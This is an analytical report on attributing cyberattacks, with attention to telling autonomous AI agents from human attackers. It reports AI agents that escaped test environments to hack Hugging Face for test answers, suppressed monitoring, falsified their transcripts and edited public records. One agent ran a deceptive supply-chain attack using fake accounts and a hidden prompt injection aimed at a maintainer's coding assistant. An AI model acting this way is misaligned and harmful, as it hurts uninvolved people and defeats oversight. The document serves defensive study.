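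The comparison is weakest on intent. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to leave the test environment. Careless containment is probably not enough for a conviction under this law. The agents chose to enter Hugging Face's systems, but a prosecutor cannot charge a model. This seems to leave a gap in the criminal law when an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. No one appears to have been charged.

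California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. It argues that the resulting danger makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community. The state can make this argument without showing that OpenAI wanted the attack.

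Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the Guardian and the BBC, adds that the suit includes a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks civil penalties. It appears to be the first suit by an American state over the incident. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents involving loss of control, but the Guardian's report did not identify the other 79. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its reports and new safeguards since July. The case was pending in mid-November, and no court had tested the allegations.

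Boone reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure, in October, that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Courts and the public need such disclosures, but a developer that expects them to be cited in a lawsuit may take longer to tell the next victim whose AI was responsible.

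## How cyberattacks are traced to a source, and how long it takes

Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence because both were willing to compare it. Investigators usually have no such partner and must infer the source from the traces the intruder left. Security companies and governments have done this for decades. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls the work tedious but argues that states have become better at it, and that they and others have attributed much of the significant cyber activity.

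### From server logs to a named culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what it did. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information and form competing hypotheses about the attacker. Senior analysts and officials then judge who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from one layer to the next, because a log can show which flaw an intruder used but rarely what the intruder wanted. The investigators Rid and Buchanan consulted were sceptical of checklists, since a new clue can make a team revisit steps it thought it had finished.

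Investigators first save logs, disk contents and memory before they are overwritten, then extract indicators of compromise from them. Some indicators are single facts, such as an internet address or a domain name. Others are hashes, short strings computed from a file that are the same for every identical copy, which let an analyst quickly check whether a program matches known malware. Indicators can also be patterns of behaviour, such as a particular style of deceptive email followed by a particular way of moving between machines.

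Suspects' habits can also help investigators identify them. American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014 partly on evidence that the officers switched off their control servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in a post containing his real email address. Working hours and language settings are easy to fake, though, and Rid and Buchanan treat them as support for a hypothesis that investigators already hold.

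Tracing an attack's route is hard. Clark and Landau (2011) explain in *Untangling Attribution* that every packet of internet data carries a source address, which the sender can forge. Forgery is useful mainly for flooding a target with junk, because any reply goes to the false address. An intruder who wants to steal files needs the replies, so the address the victim sees is normally real. But, as in Lin's San Francisco example, it often belongs to someone else's hijacked computer, and the intruder may use a chain of several. Investigators need records from each computer to trace the intruder. If one is in a country that won't help, they may be unable to trace the attack any further, and anecdotal evidence suggests that attackers choose such countries deliberately. Even a cooperative internet provider may be unable to identify its customer, because, as Lin notes, some providers share one address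 among many subscribers.

Some officials have proposed redesigning the internet so that every packet carries a personal identifier. Clark and Landau think this would do little against attacks routed through a chain of computers, since an intruder who controls another person's computer bypasses that person's credentials. The redesign would also expose dissidents, journalists and undercover police.

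Investigators therefore look for links between attacks as well as tracing the route of each one. Attackers reuse servers and domain names to save money, and rented servers leave registration records. Lin's main example is a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant on a group it called APT1. ("APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for an organised group that runs long campaigns.) Mandiant traced much of the group's traffic to blocks of addresses in Shanghai and found that most of its remote sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It also connected email addresses in domain registrations to online personas. It then identified a Chinese army unit, Unit 61398, in the same part of the city, with a similar mission and staff trained in relevant skills. Mandiant had high confidence in the match, but conceded that another secret organisation of Chinese speakers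 could have been doing the same work just outside the unit's base.

Investigators can also compare an attacker's code and methods with those of known groups. Rare code is much better evidence than widely available hacking tools, which reveal little. For example, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared modules that hardly anyone else could have obtained.

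States can add intelligence from outside the attacked network. When intruders broke into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies in the late 1990s, investigators used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead photographs for new communications equipment on suspect buildings. They eventually blamed the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Agencies can also place monitoring tools in an adversary's networks before any attack, which reportedly helped the United States attribute the Sony Pictures hack to North Korea. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

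The investigators then state how confident they are, and someone decides whether to publish. Publication can expose secret sources, but it lets outsiders test the evidence and helps other victims defend themselves. It can also disrupt the attacker. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, dismantled it within an hour of a report by the security company Kaspersky. After Mandiant's report on APT1, the group stopped for 41 days and stayed less active than normal until nearly 160 days after the report. Publicity might also disrupt a rogue AI, but it could prompt the AI to move before defenders had found all its machines.

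How thoroughly victims investigate an intrusion depends on the damage it does. Rid and Buchanan observe that a company may ignore an intrusion that caused no obvious harm, or fix the flaw without investigating its origin. An AI that quietly used a little computing power on each of many networks might never be thoroughly investigated.

### How long public accusations have taken

Identifying an attacker is separate from publicly accusing one. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, notes that companies can help with technical attribution but only governments can impose sanctions. The table shows how many days passed from when an attack became publicly known until private researchers first publicly linked it to a known group, and until the American government made a public accusation.

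| Attack | Became known | Private researchers' link | American government's accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures: intruders wiped computers and leaked files | 24 November 2014 | 10 days | 25 days (North Korea) |
| WannaCry: a worm locked files worldwide, including in British hospitals | 12 May 2017 | 3 days | 220 days (North Korea) |
| NotPetya: a destructive worm spread from Ukrainian accounting software | 27 June 2017 | 3 days | 233 days (Russia) |
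| SolarWinds: spies hid code in updates to network software | 13 December 2020 | No firm early link | 23 days ("likely Russian"), 123 days (Russia's foreign intelligence service) |
| Viasat: an attack disabled satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 35 days | 75 days (Russia) |
| Bybit: thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency | 21 February 2025 | Same day | 5 days (North Korea) |

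Kuehn (2023) dates the Viasat accusation, made jointly with allies, to 10 May 2022. In three other cases, officials assigned blame before the formal accusation. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya after four days, and a British minister blamed North Korea for WannaCry after 168 days. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, blamed Russia for SolarWinds in a radio interview after five days, but the next day President Trump suggested that it might have been China.

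The researchers made their links quickly because the attackers had reused code, servers or cryptocurrency wallets that someone recognised. Their claims were also weaker, since the code WannaCry shares with earlier North Korean malware does not show who released it, and the Viasat researchers had only medium confidence in their link.

Governments need more evidence than this, but lack of evidence doesn't explain the whole delay. In June 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that the US National Security Agency had linked WannaCry to North Korea with moderate confidence, about six months before the White House publicly blamed North Korea. A government may wait in order to protect its sources, bring allies along or prepare sanctions.

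A government may accuse first and publish evidence later. In June 2016, the security company CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for hacking the Democratic National Committee, and the American government did the same in October. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, a law review article, the technical report that American agencies released on 29 December offered little forensic evidence for the October statement. This is one reason to want accusers outside government. Eichensehr (2020) argues that any central attribution body should supplement the current mix of public and private attributors, not replace it, because having many attributors makes accusations more likely to strengthen defences and deter attacks.

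These six cases are famous, and investigators solved all of them, so they probably make attribution look easier than it is. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, an academic database, records attribution dates for many more attacks and would give a better estimate of how long attribution takes. The times given here also leave out the period before an attack is discovered. The SolarWinds intruders began distributing malicious updates in March 2020, about nine months before anyone noticed.

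The researchers' column is more relevant to a cloud company deciding whether to suspend an account, and it mostly shows days. Sanctions and countermeasures depend on the government column, which mostly shows weeks or months. Both columns cover groups with a track record, which a newly escaped AI would not have. The Hugging Face case took only eleven days because the developer recognised its own machines.

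### Olympic Destroyer: a false flag and its exposure

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down the organisers' Wi-Fi, website and other systems. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and within days found similarities to the tools of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. These similarities could not all be reliable evidence of its source.

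Kaspersky found a seemingly much stronger clue in the Rich header, a little-known block of data that Microsoft's programming tools insert into the programs they build. It records which versions of the tools the programmer used. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance, and few people would think of forging it.

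Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed an old set of tools, but the code was built with a newer set, so someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky's findings, published in March 2018, showed that the attacker wanted investigators to blame North Korea. This made North Korea a less likely culprit but did not identify the real one.

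Better evidence came from the servers and domains the attackers used. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, started from the infected documents used to get into Olympic networks and followed the servers behind them to a domain that had been used in the 2016 intrusions into American election systems. In October 2020, 983 days after the ceremony, American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence with this and other attacks. Unnamed American officials had told the *Washington Post* within about two weeks of the ceremony that Russia was responsible.

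The forgers had copied one trace perfectly, but the others didn't match it. Investigators usually catch false flags through such mismatches, so they want several kinds of evidence that an attacker would have to fake separately. This takes time, and a defender who had to act in the first week would have had a forged header pointing to North Korea but not yet the analysis that discredited it.

A cruder deception followed the Democratic National Committee hack, when a supposed lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 claimed responsibility. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* cites the episode as a misidentification, since American officials later found that Russian agencies had invented him. But CrowdStrike had blamed Russia for the hack the day before Guccifer 2.0 appeared, so the persona confused the public more than the investigators.

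### Whether AI attackers leave distinguishable fingerprints

Comparing an attacker's methods with those of known groups works only if the groups behave differently. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested a single AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by telling it to imitate three Russian groups, one Chinese group and Lazarus in turn. Its instructions came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that known groups use.

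Each imitation attacked two simulated networks, one corporate and one military, while a second AI defended them. The defender was either the same model or a much smaller one, and there were 20runs in total. The defender had a 30-minute head start, and each run lasted about six hours. The attackers broke into the corporate network every time and took over two to 12 machines. On the military network, which was divided into separate segments by barriers, the defender held off the attacker or fought to a draw every time, although one attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

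All 20 attacks began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. A defender who stopped an attack at that point could not have told from its methods which group the AI was imitating. In eight of the ten corporate runs, the attacker also took over Velociraptor, a program the defender was using to manage its machines, and issued commands through it. None of the five group profiles includes that technique.

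The imitations differed only deeper in the network. For example, the AI logged in with stolen password hashes when imitating APT28, a Russian military group, but copied password data by posing as one of the network's central servers when imitating APT29, which belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In the corporate runs, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the AI used appear in the official profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a capable model can now run a plausible false flag.

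The finding about opening moves is convincing because it held in every run. The claim about impersonation is weaker. Many groups share common techniques, so a match of 55 to 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well the same actions fit the other four groups. The human supervisor who checked the results knew which group the AI was imitating, and no analysts had to identify it blind. The AI also wrote no custom malware, sent none of its control traffic through encrypted channels and did nothing to hinder forensic analysis. Custom code helped make Stuxnet and Duqu recognisable, and Olympic Destroyer's forgers had to imitate a detail inside a program file, which this experiment did not attempt.

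All the attackers also used the same model and supporting software, which may explain some of the similarity. An early test with different software reproduced distinctive signatures for two of the five groups.

Still, the result implies that if human groups and uncontrolled AIs all run similar models, their methods will reveal less about who they are. Investigators will then have to depend more on servers, payments and intelligence, even if a rogue AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

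### Tracing an agent through its vendor's records

AI agents also leave evidence that human attackers don't. Most capable agents send everything they read to a model running on a vendor's computers, and the vendor logs it under a customer account. The victim can't see that account, and the vendor can't see the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link the harm to the account.

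An authorised body, such as a police force, places a marker, or "canary", where the agent will read it. The authorised body notes the time and asks each vendor to search its logs for the marker in a narrow window around then. If the marker turns up, the vendor knows which account was running the agent. Each vendor searches its own logs, so the authorised body doesn't see other customers' conversations.

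The simplest marker is a random string, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. The vendor can look for it with a text search, which in the tests found every string that reached the model. But a malicious operator can destroy the string with a filter that rewrites text before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a way of speaking. They planted five such properties at a time and counted a match when the vendor's software detected at least three of them in conversations, or at least four in the other settings.

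| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found, operator rephrases everything | Found, operator rewrites known properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the fourth column, the operator knows the full list of properties that investigators might use, but not which five they chose. Rewriting all of them is an effective way to evade detection in conversations, which are short. Planting nine properties instead of five raised the detection rate in conversations to 84.7 per cent. Rewriting also makes the agent less capable, because the properties carry information it needs. In one set of hacking tests, rewriting cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39 to 17 per cent.

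If 100,000 sessions were active during the window, a false-match rate of 3.6 per cent would flag about 3,600 innocent ones. A stricter setting found 79 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched only 0.2 per cent of the others. That rate would still flag about 200 innocent sessions. Chocron and colleagues intend the output as a ranked list for people to review, and a match would be a poor basis for automatic suspension. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Random strings largely avoid false matches, so they are the better choice whenever nobody is filtering the agent's input.

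An agent that has escaped its operator may well have no such filter, and the method could have helped in July 2026. Investigators don't have to plant a marker, because any text the agent has read will work if it is long enough and unique within the search window. Hugging Face could presumably have sent the major developers some distinctive internal text that the agents had opened. OpenAI might then have found a match in its records within hours, if it had searched records of internal tests as well as customers' accounts.

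The method does not work on an AI running outside a vendor's systems, such as a rogue AI on stolen machines, and Chocron and colleagues exclude that case. It also depends on vendors keeping suitable logs and answering requests honestly.

### How much time faster log analysis saves

AI can speed up the defenders' work too, as it did when Hugging Face analysed its attacker's logs. Balassone and colleagues had a model turn each run's raw logs into a timeline and a list of techniques, which a person checked against the logs and corrected. That check seems especially necessary for attribution. Balassone and colleagues cite work by Mezzi and colleagues showing that language models give inconsistent and overconfident answers when asked which group was behind an attack.

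The AI defenders in the same experiment performed less well. They took between eight minutes and about two hours to notice an attacker, and they missed some attacks completely (four according to the paper's table, three according to its text). Detection speed also mattered less than preparation. In the run with the eight-minute detection, the attacker still went on to take over all 12 machines. Changing the default passwords on security tools beforehand limited attackers more than anything the defenders did during the attack.

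Reading logs is only part of the delay, and often not the longest part. AI should save the most time when the defender already holds the evidence, as Hugging Face did. It should save the least when the evidence is on someone else's computer, because a model can't make a foreign internet provider hand over its records or recover logs that the provider has deleted. Faster analysis would also have done little to shorten the six months between the National Security Agency's reported assessment of who was behind WannaCry and the White House's accusation.

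## Telling an autonomous AI from people using AI tools

Server logs can show that software carried out an intrusion, but they rarely show whether a person told it to. Hugging Face judged within days that its attacker was an autonomous agent, but could not tell whether anyone was giving it orders. The answer affects what a defender should do next, because police can arrest people and governments can deter them, whereas stopping an AI that nobody controls means finding every copy of it.

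### A scale of autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for several different arrangements. The scale below runs from an AI used as a tool to one under nobody's control.

| Arrangement | What people decide | What the AI decides | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Every action | Only the details of each action | A human instruction before each action |
| Approval of key moves | The goal, the targets and the riskiest steps | How to carry out each stage | Human messages at a few important points |
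| Single prompt | The goal | Targets and methods | One instruction, then a long run of actions |
| Off-task | A different goal, often a legitimate one | To do things nobody asked for | An assigned task that doesn't cover the actions |
| No operator | Nothing | Everything, including how to keep running | No instruction from anyone, on any channel |

Most of these records belong to the operator or to the company hosting the model. An agent working from a single prompt and an agent with no operator could send a victim the same traffic for days, because the only difference is one message that the victim never receives. Proving that there was no operator is also harder than proving that there was one, since investigators could always have missed a message.

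The best-known example of people approving an AI's key moves is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it.

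That percentage measures only how much of the work the AI did, and people can hand over nine-tenths of the work while still making the most important decisions. Several security researchers also objected that outsiders couldn't check the report, because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. But every instruction to Claude passed through Anthropic's servers, so the company could see better than any victim that people were involved. Its finding that people were involved seems fairly solid, while the 80 to 90 per cent is probably best treated as a rough estimate.

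UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) summarises a 30 July analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks of a campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker who uses the name knaithe. The hacker sent one instruction over the messaging app Telegram to an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then left it to work. The agent first targeted servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, and got stuck. Without being told to switch, it then checked how widely ten families of software were deployed, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for recent attack code, and settled on an automation program called n8n.

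The agent tried more than 460 targets and broke into none. The hacker attacked the campaign's three confirmed victims by hand. A victim who learned that the campaign used an autonomous agent might easily have blamed the agent for the hacker's break-in. Researchers could reconstruct the single prompt and what followed only because the agent had accidentally exposed its own files, including a full session log, on the internet.

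No public case clearly belongs in the bottom row of the table. OpenAI's agents went far beyond their task in July 2026, but they did so during a test that OpenAI had started and could stop.

### The UK test incident from the maintainer's side

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents real internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

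In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent targeted the maintainer (the person who decides which changes go into a program) of myNetwork, an open-source network scanner. An account called miraholt31 proposed an update. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, warned on the program's page that the update contained hidden malware. miraholt31 insisted it was harmless, and a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed.

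SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that, besides making this argument, the agent sent deceptive emails, some with malicious downloads, to the maintainer and another developer. It also posted a bug report on another of the maintainer's projects, with hidden instructions meant for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. The maintainer rejected the update for security reasons.

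Both accounts belonged to the agent, but the maintainer could see little that would have revealed this. Human attackers use fake accounts too. Whoever planted the backdoor that an engineer discovered in the widely used xz-utils software in 2024 had apparently used several to pressure its maintainer. Demir told Reuters (2026) that he had taken his opponent for a human because it was clearly lying to him. Reuters could not reach the maintainer in the agent's case, so it isn't clear whether they suspected an AI.

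According to AISI's own records, the agent chose this target because it had found the domain of the maintainer's email address among data inside the test network and wrongly concluded that infecting the maintainer's software would give it control of a machine it was supposed to attack. From outside, the same behaviour looked like an ordinary criminal trying to insert malware into someone else's program.

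GitHub could see more than the maintainer, but its evidence was also ambiguous. The agents created accounts through services that hide where traffic comes from, as criminals often do. Some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so separate runs could have looked like one persistent user.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through the anonymity network Tor. It stopped all the runs within an hour and later contacted the people affected. The maintainer could then learn what had happened from the organisation running the agent, whereas a criminal operator would be very unlikely to volunteer that information. But the maintainer could reject the code without knowing who was behind it, and GitHub could suspend the accounts for deception and hacking in either case.

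### Which traces experts trust

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that would help outsiders detect an AI beyond human control. The researchers, working through a programme at Arcadia Impact, interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the analysis of public information, but only three of the interviews tested the proposed behavioural signs. The study came out in June 2026, before the July incidents, and the experts knew of no confirmed rogue AI attack to compare their ideas with.

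All three experts distrusted timing as evidence. An AI can work around the clock or carry out thousands of tasks very quickly, but attackers learned long ago to randomise their software's timing so that it looks less mechanical. A rogue AI could do the same, or work only during office hours. One expert added that an agent with no deadline might divide its work into ordinary steps and so look human without trying to.

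The experts had the most confidence in comparing what an intruder produces with what its apparent aim requires. One sign of an autonomous AI is excessive thoroughness. A person disguising malicious code might rename a few variables and scramble one function, while an AI might scramble the entire codebase. Another sign is great skill used on a trivial objective. The experts also suggested checking for signs of preparation. Human criminals often buy stolen passwords or tools from one another, which leaves traces in online markets, while an AI that did everything itself would leave no such traces.

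Single actions are much less informative. The same command generally produces the same log entry whether a person typed it, a script ran it or a model chose it. One of the experts, a cybersecurity professional, said that all his offensive work had gone through software even before language models became common. He had not seen individual actions in AI-driven attacks look much different from those in human ones. Any difference would have to show up over a whole campaign, for example in a series of decisions that make little sense for a human attacker.

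The experts' preferred signs are probably better evidence that an AI did the work than that nobody was directing it. Human attackers take shortcuts because their time and energy are limited, but someone who gives an agent a single prompt and walks away has no such reason to stop it early. knaithe's agent went through hundreds of targets indiscriminately on one man's instruction.

Network traffic has the same limitation. Another interviewee said the most reliable detection strategy available was to monitor connections to the companies that run large models. Such monitoring can show that a machine is using a model, but many developers' machines do this legitimately, so Bollinger and colleagues don't consider the volume of traffic a reliable sign by itself. Monitoring these connections also wouldn't catch an AI running its own copy of a model on stolen hardware.

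In an interview, one software engineer called it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and advised defenders to treat an agent as they would a human intruder. That seems a sensible rule for containment. For anything stronger, an investigator should report separately how likely it is that an AI carried out the actions and how likely it is that no person was directing it. The evidence for the first will usually be much better.

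### Why an AI's own records need corroboration

An AI's transcripts, which record its commands and written reasoning, are the most obvious place to look for signs of a human operator, but an AI that can access its transcripts may also be able to change them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of them. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, not to frustrate a later investigation.

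This hardly weakens the review's main findings, which rest on many transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. But the 7 per cent includes only the falsification that the reviewers detected. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the true figure could be higher. A defender who recovers a single transcript from a hijacked server would be far less able to tell if it was false.

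Agents can alter public records too. When Demir challenged the myNetwork update, the agent edited its earlier GitHub activity to make it look harmless.

A complete, unaltered transcript can still mislead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The written reasoning is evidence of what the model produced before it acted, but it may not correctly explain why the model acted.

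Investigators should therefore compare an AI's records with records it could not have changed. These might include the victim's logs, the hosting company's bills and the model vendor's copy of the conversation. In the knaithe case, OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked some of the hacker's requests and that it had eventually disabled a linked account. This supports the researchers' view that he relied on DeepSeek because it was more permissive, but it doesn't show how closely he supervised the agent. Telegram's records would be better evidence of his supervision, unless he also used another channel.

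### A worked example of the base-rate problem

Even good evidence of autonomy may leave a defender with a low probability, because truly autonomous intrusions are probably rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of the intrusions under consideration are autonomous and the rest have people directing them. An investigator then finds evidence that is 20 times likelier to appear in an autonomous intrusion than in one with a human director. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the initial odds by 20:

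- odds before the evidence: 1 to 99
- odds after the evidence: 20 to 99
- probability of autonomy: 20 ÷ (20 + 99), or about 17 per cent

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 intrusions are autonomous and people direct the rest. If evidence of autonomy turns up in 80 per cent of the autonomous intrusions and 4 per cent of the human-directed ones, investigators will find it in 80 autonomous cases and 396 human-directed ones. Most of the cases that look autonomous in this example are false alarms, because human-directed intrusions are so much more common.

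The result depends heavily on the starting figure, or base rate. The last column below shows the result after adding a second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first.

| Share of intrusions that are autonomous | After one piece of evidence | After two independent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |
| 25% | 87% | 99% |

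Independent evidence is hard to get. Two passages in the same transcript aren't independent, because someone who forged one could also have forged the other. A transcript and matching records from the model's vendor are much closer to independent.

Nobody seems to know what share of intrusions are carried out by autonomous AI. According to one of the experts in *Signals in the Noise*, the teams that defend company networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know this to stop it. AI developers have better records, but not of the intrusions that victims face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic searched a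 very wide range of transcripts, mostly unrelated to hacking, while AISI was deliberately running hacking tests with safeguards off, so neither figure shows how often autonomous AI is behind a real intrusion.

The base rate also depends on what counts as autonomous. There were several cases in July 2026 alone if the term includes agents that stray from an assigned task. If it means only an AI with no operator, there may not have been any yet, and even 1 per cent could be much too high. The right figure also depends on the victim. A platform that hosts AI models and test data might reasonably start with a higher figure than a hospital, and both should raise theirs if more agents escape their tests.

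### Mistakes in both directions

People might pose as a rogue AI to escape blame. A criminal gang could benefit if the police spent weeks looking for a runaway model, and a state could benefit if the law treats an attack with no human operator differently. The gang could do this simply by letting a real agent carry out the attack and then deleting the one prompt that started it. If defenders believed the story, they might have the agent's model shut down while the gang carried on with another.

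Such impostors could be a serious problem even if they were rare. People direct 9,900 of the 10,000 imaginary intrusions. If one in a hundred of these were staged to look like the work of a rogue AI, there would be 99 fakes and 100 truly autonomous intrusions. Some of the autonomous ones would probably look human, by design or accident, so the fakes could easily outnumber the real cases that investigators recognised. Conspicuous signs of a rogue AI therefore deserve extra suspicion.

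A rogue AI posing as people would have an easier task, because most people assume that an account with a human name belongs to a human. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that contributed to open-source projects under the name Kai Gritun. Its GitHub profile and commercial website didn't disclose that it was an AI, and it revealed this only when it emailed Nolan Lawson, an engineer at the security company Socket. The email passed the usual authentication checks, but these only test whether a message comes from the domain it claims, so an AI's email can pass them. Someone presumably set this agent up, but an AI with no operator could use the same disguise.

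Investigators deceived into thinking that a person was behind an autonomous AI's attacks would look for someone to arrest, and they might find one. The AI could have rented its servers with a stolen identity, or hired someone who did not know who the employer was. An arrest would then seem to close the case while copies of the AI kept running. Further attacks after the arrest would not prove that the AI had no operator, because an agent that someone had launched with a single prompt might also keep working while that person was in custody.

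## Why motive is weak evidence about an AI attacker

When the traces of a crime don't show who committed it, investigators often ask who stood to gain. In a cyberattack, this helps them choose among suspects whose tools and servers look alike. But the method depends on outsiders being able to guess what the attacker would gain, and an AI may be pursuing a goal that makes sense only inside a test the victim has never heard of.

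### How investigators use motive

Motive is usually one kind of evidence among several. The US Congressional Research Service's survey of cyberattacks, *Cybersecurity*, describes how government investigators combine technical traces with analysis of intent, such as why the attacker chose this victim. Zeltser's *Six signals for threat attribution* lists targeting intent as one of the six signals.

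A known motive can make ambiguous technical evidence persuasive because it raises investigators' initial estimate that the suspect is responsible. Suppose intruders use code that is five times as likely to appear in an attack by a certain country as in one by anyone else. If investigators first put the chance that the country was responsible at 5 per cent, the code would raise it to about 21 per cent. If they started at 50 per cent because the country had just threatened the victim, the same code would raise it to about 83 per cent. Real investigators rarely have a firm starting figure. *Honing Cyber Attribution* criticises efforts to tie hacker groups to states as largely subjective, and says analysts use motive to make the link.

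In the Sony Pictures case, the motive seemed obvious. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, and North Korea had called the film an act of war and threatened a merciless response. In public, the FBI based its case against North Korea mainly on technical evidence. It said the malware resembled code from earlier North Korean attacks, and that internet addresses linked to North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware. Outsiders found these claims hard to assess, but the apparent motive made them easier to believe.

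Sceptics could point to other motives. Sony had laid off staff that year, and the security company Norse suggested that a former employee was involved. Three days before the attack became public, the intruders had emailed Sony executives asking for money, without mentioning the film. The motive could therefore have been revenge by a state, a personal grudge or extortion. Later evidence depended less on motive. The FBI's director said in January 2015 that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide their connections, which exposed IP addresses used only by North Koreans. In 2018 prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, based partly on email accounts that investigators had traced.

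A false flag exploits suspicion based on motive, so it should work best when the scapegoat already has a quarrel with the victim. The forged header in Olympic Destroyer pointed to North Korea, an old enemy of South Korea, the host country. Russia also had a motive, because Olympic officials had barred its national team over doping. The motive and the planted clue can look like independent evidence against the same suspect, but the forger may have chosen the clue to fit the motive.

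*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that motives and political tensions will remain useful clues as AI does more of the technical work. That seems right when people direct the AI, because a state or a gang still has the motives it had before, but it is much less clear when the AI acts without human direction.

### A goal the victim cannot see

Hugging Face offered no motive when it disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier quotes, reports that the agents accessed only five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, or to a similar test, CyberGym. When it wrote the timeline, Hugging Face already knew about OpenAI's test, and it inferred that the agents had wanted to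 steal the solutions.

If Hugging Face had noticed this pattern earlier and asked who would benefit from stolen test solutions, investigators could have found the right company and still wrongly accused its staff of ordering a theft. The obvious suspects would have been AI companies that wanted a higher score to advertise, a short list that included OpenAI. But OpenAI was running the test to measure its models, and stolen answers would have spoiled the measurement.

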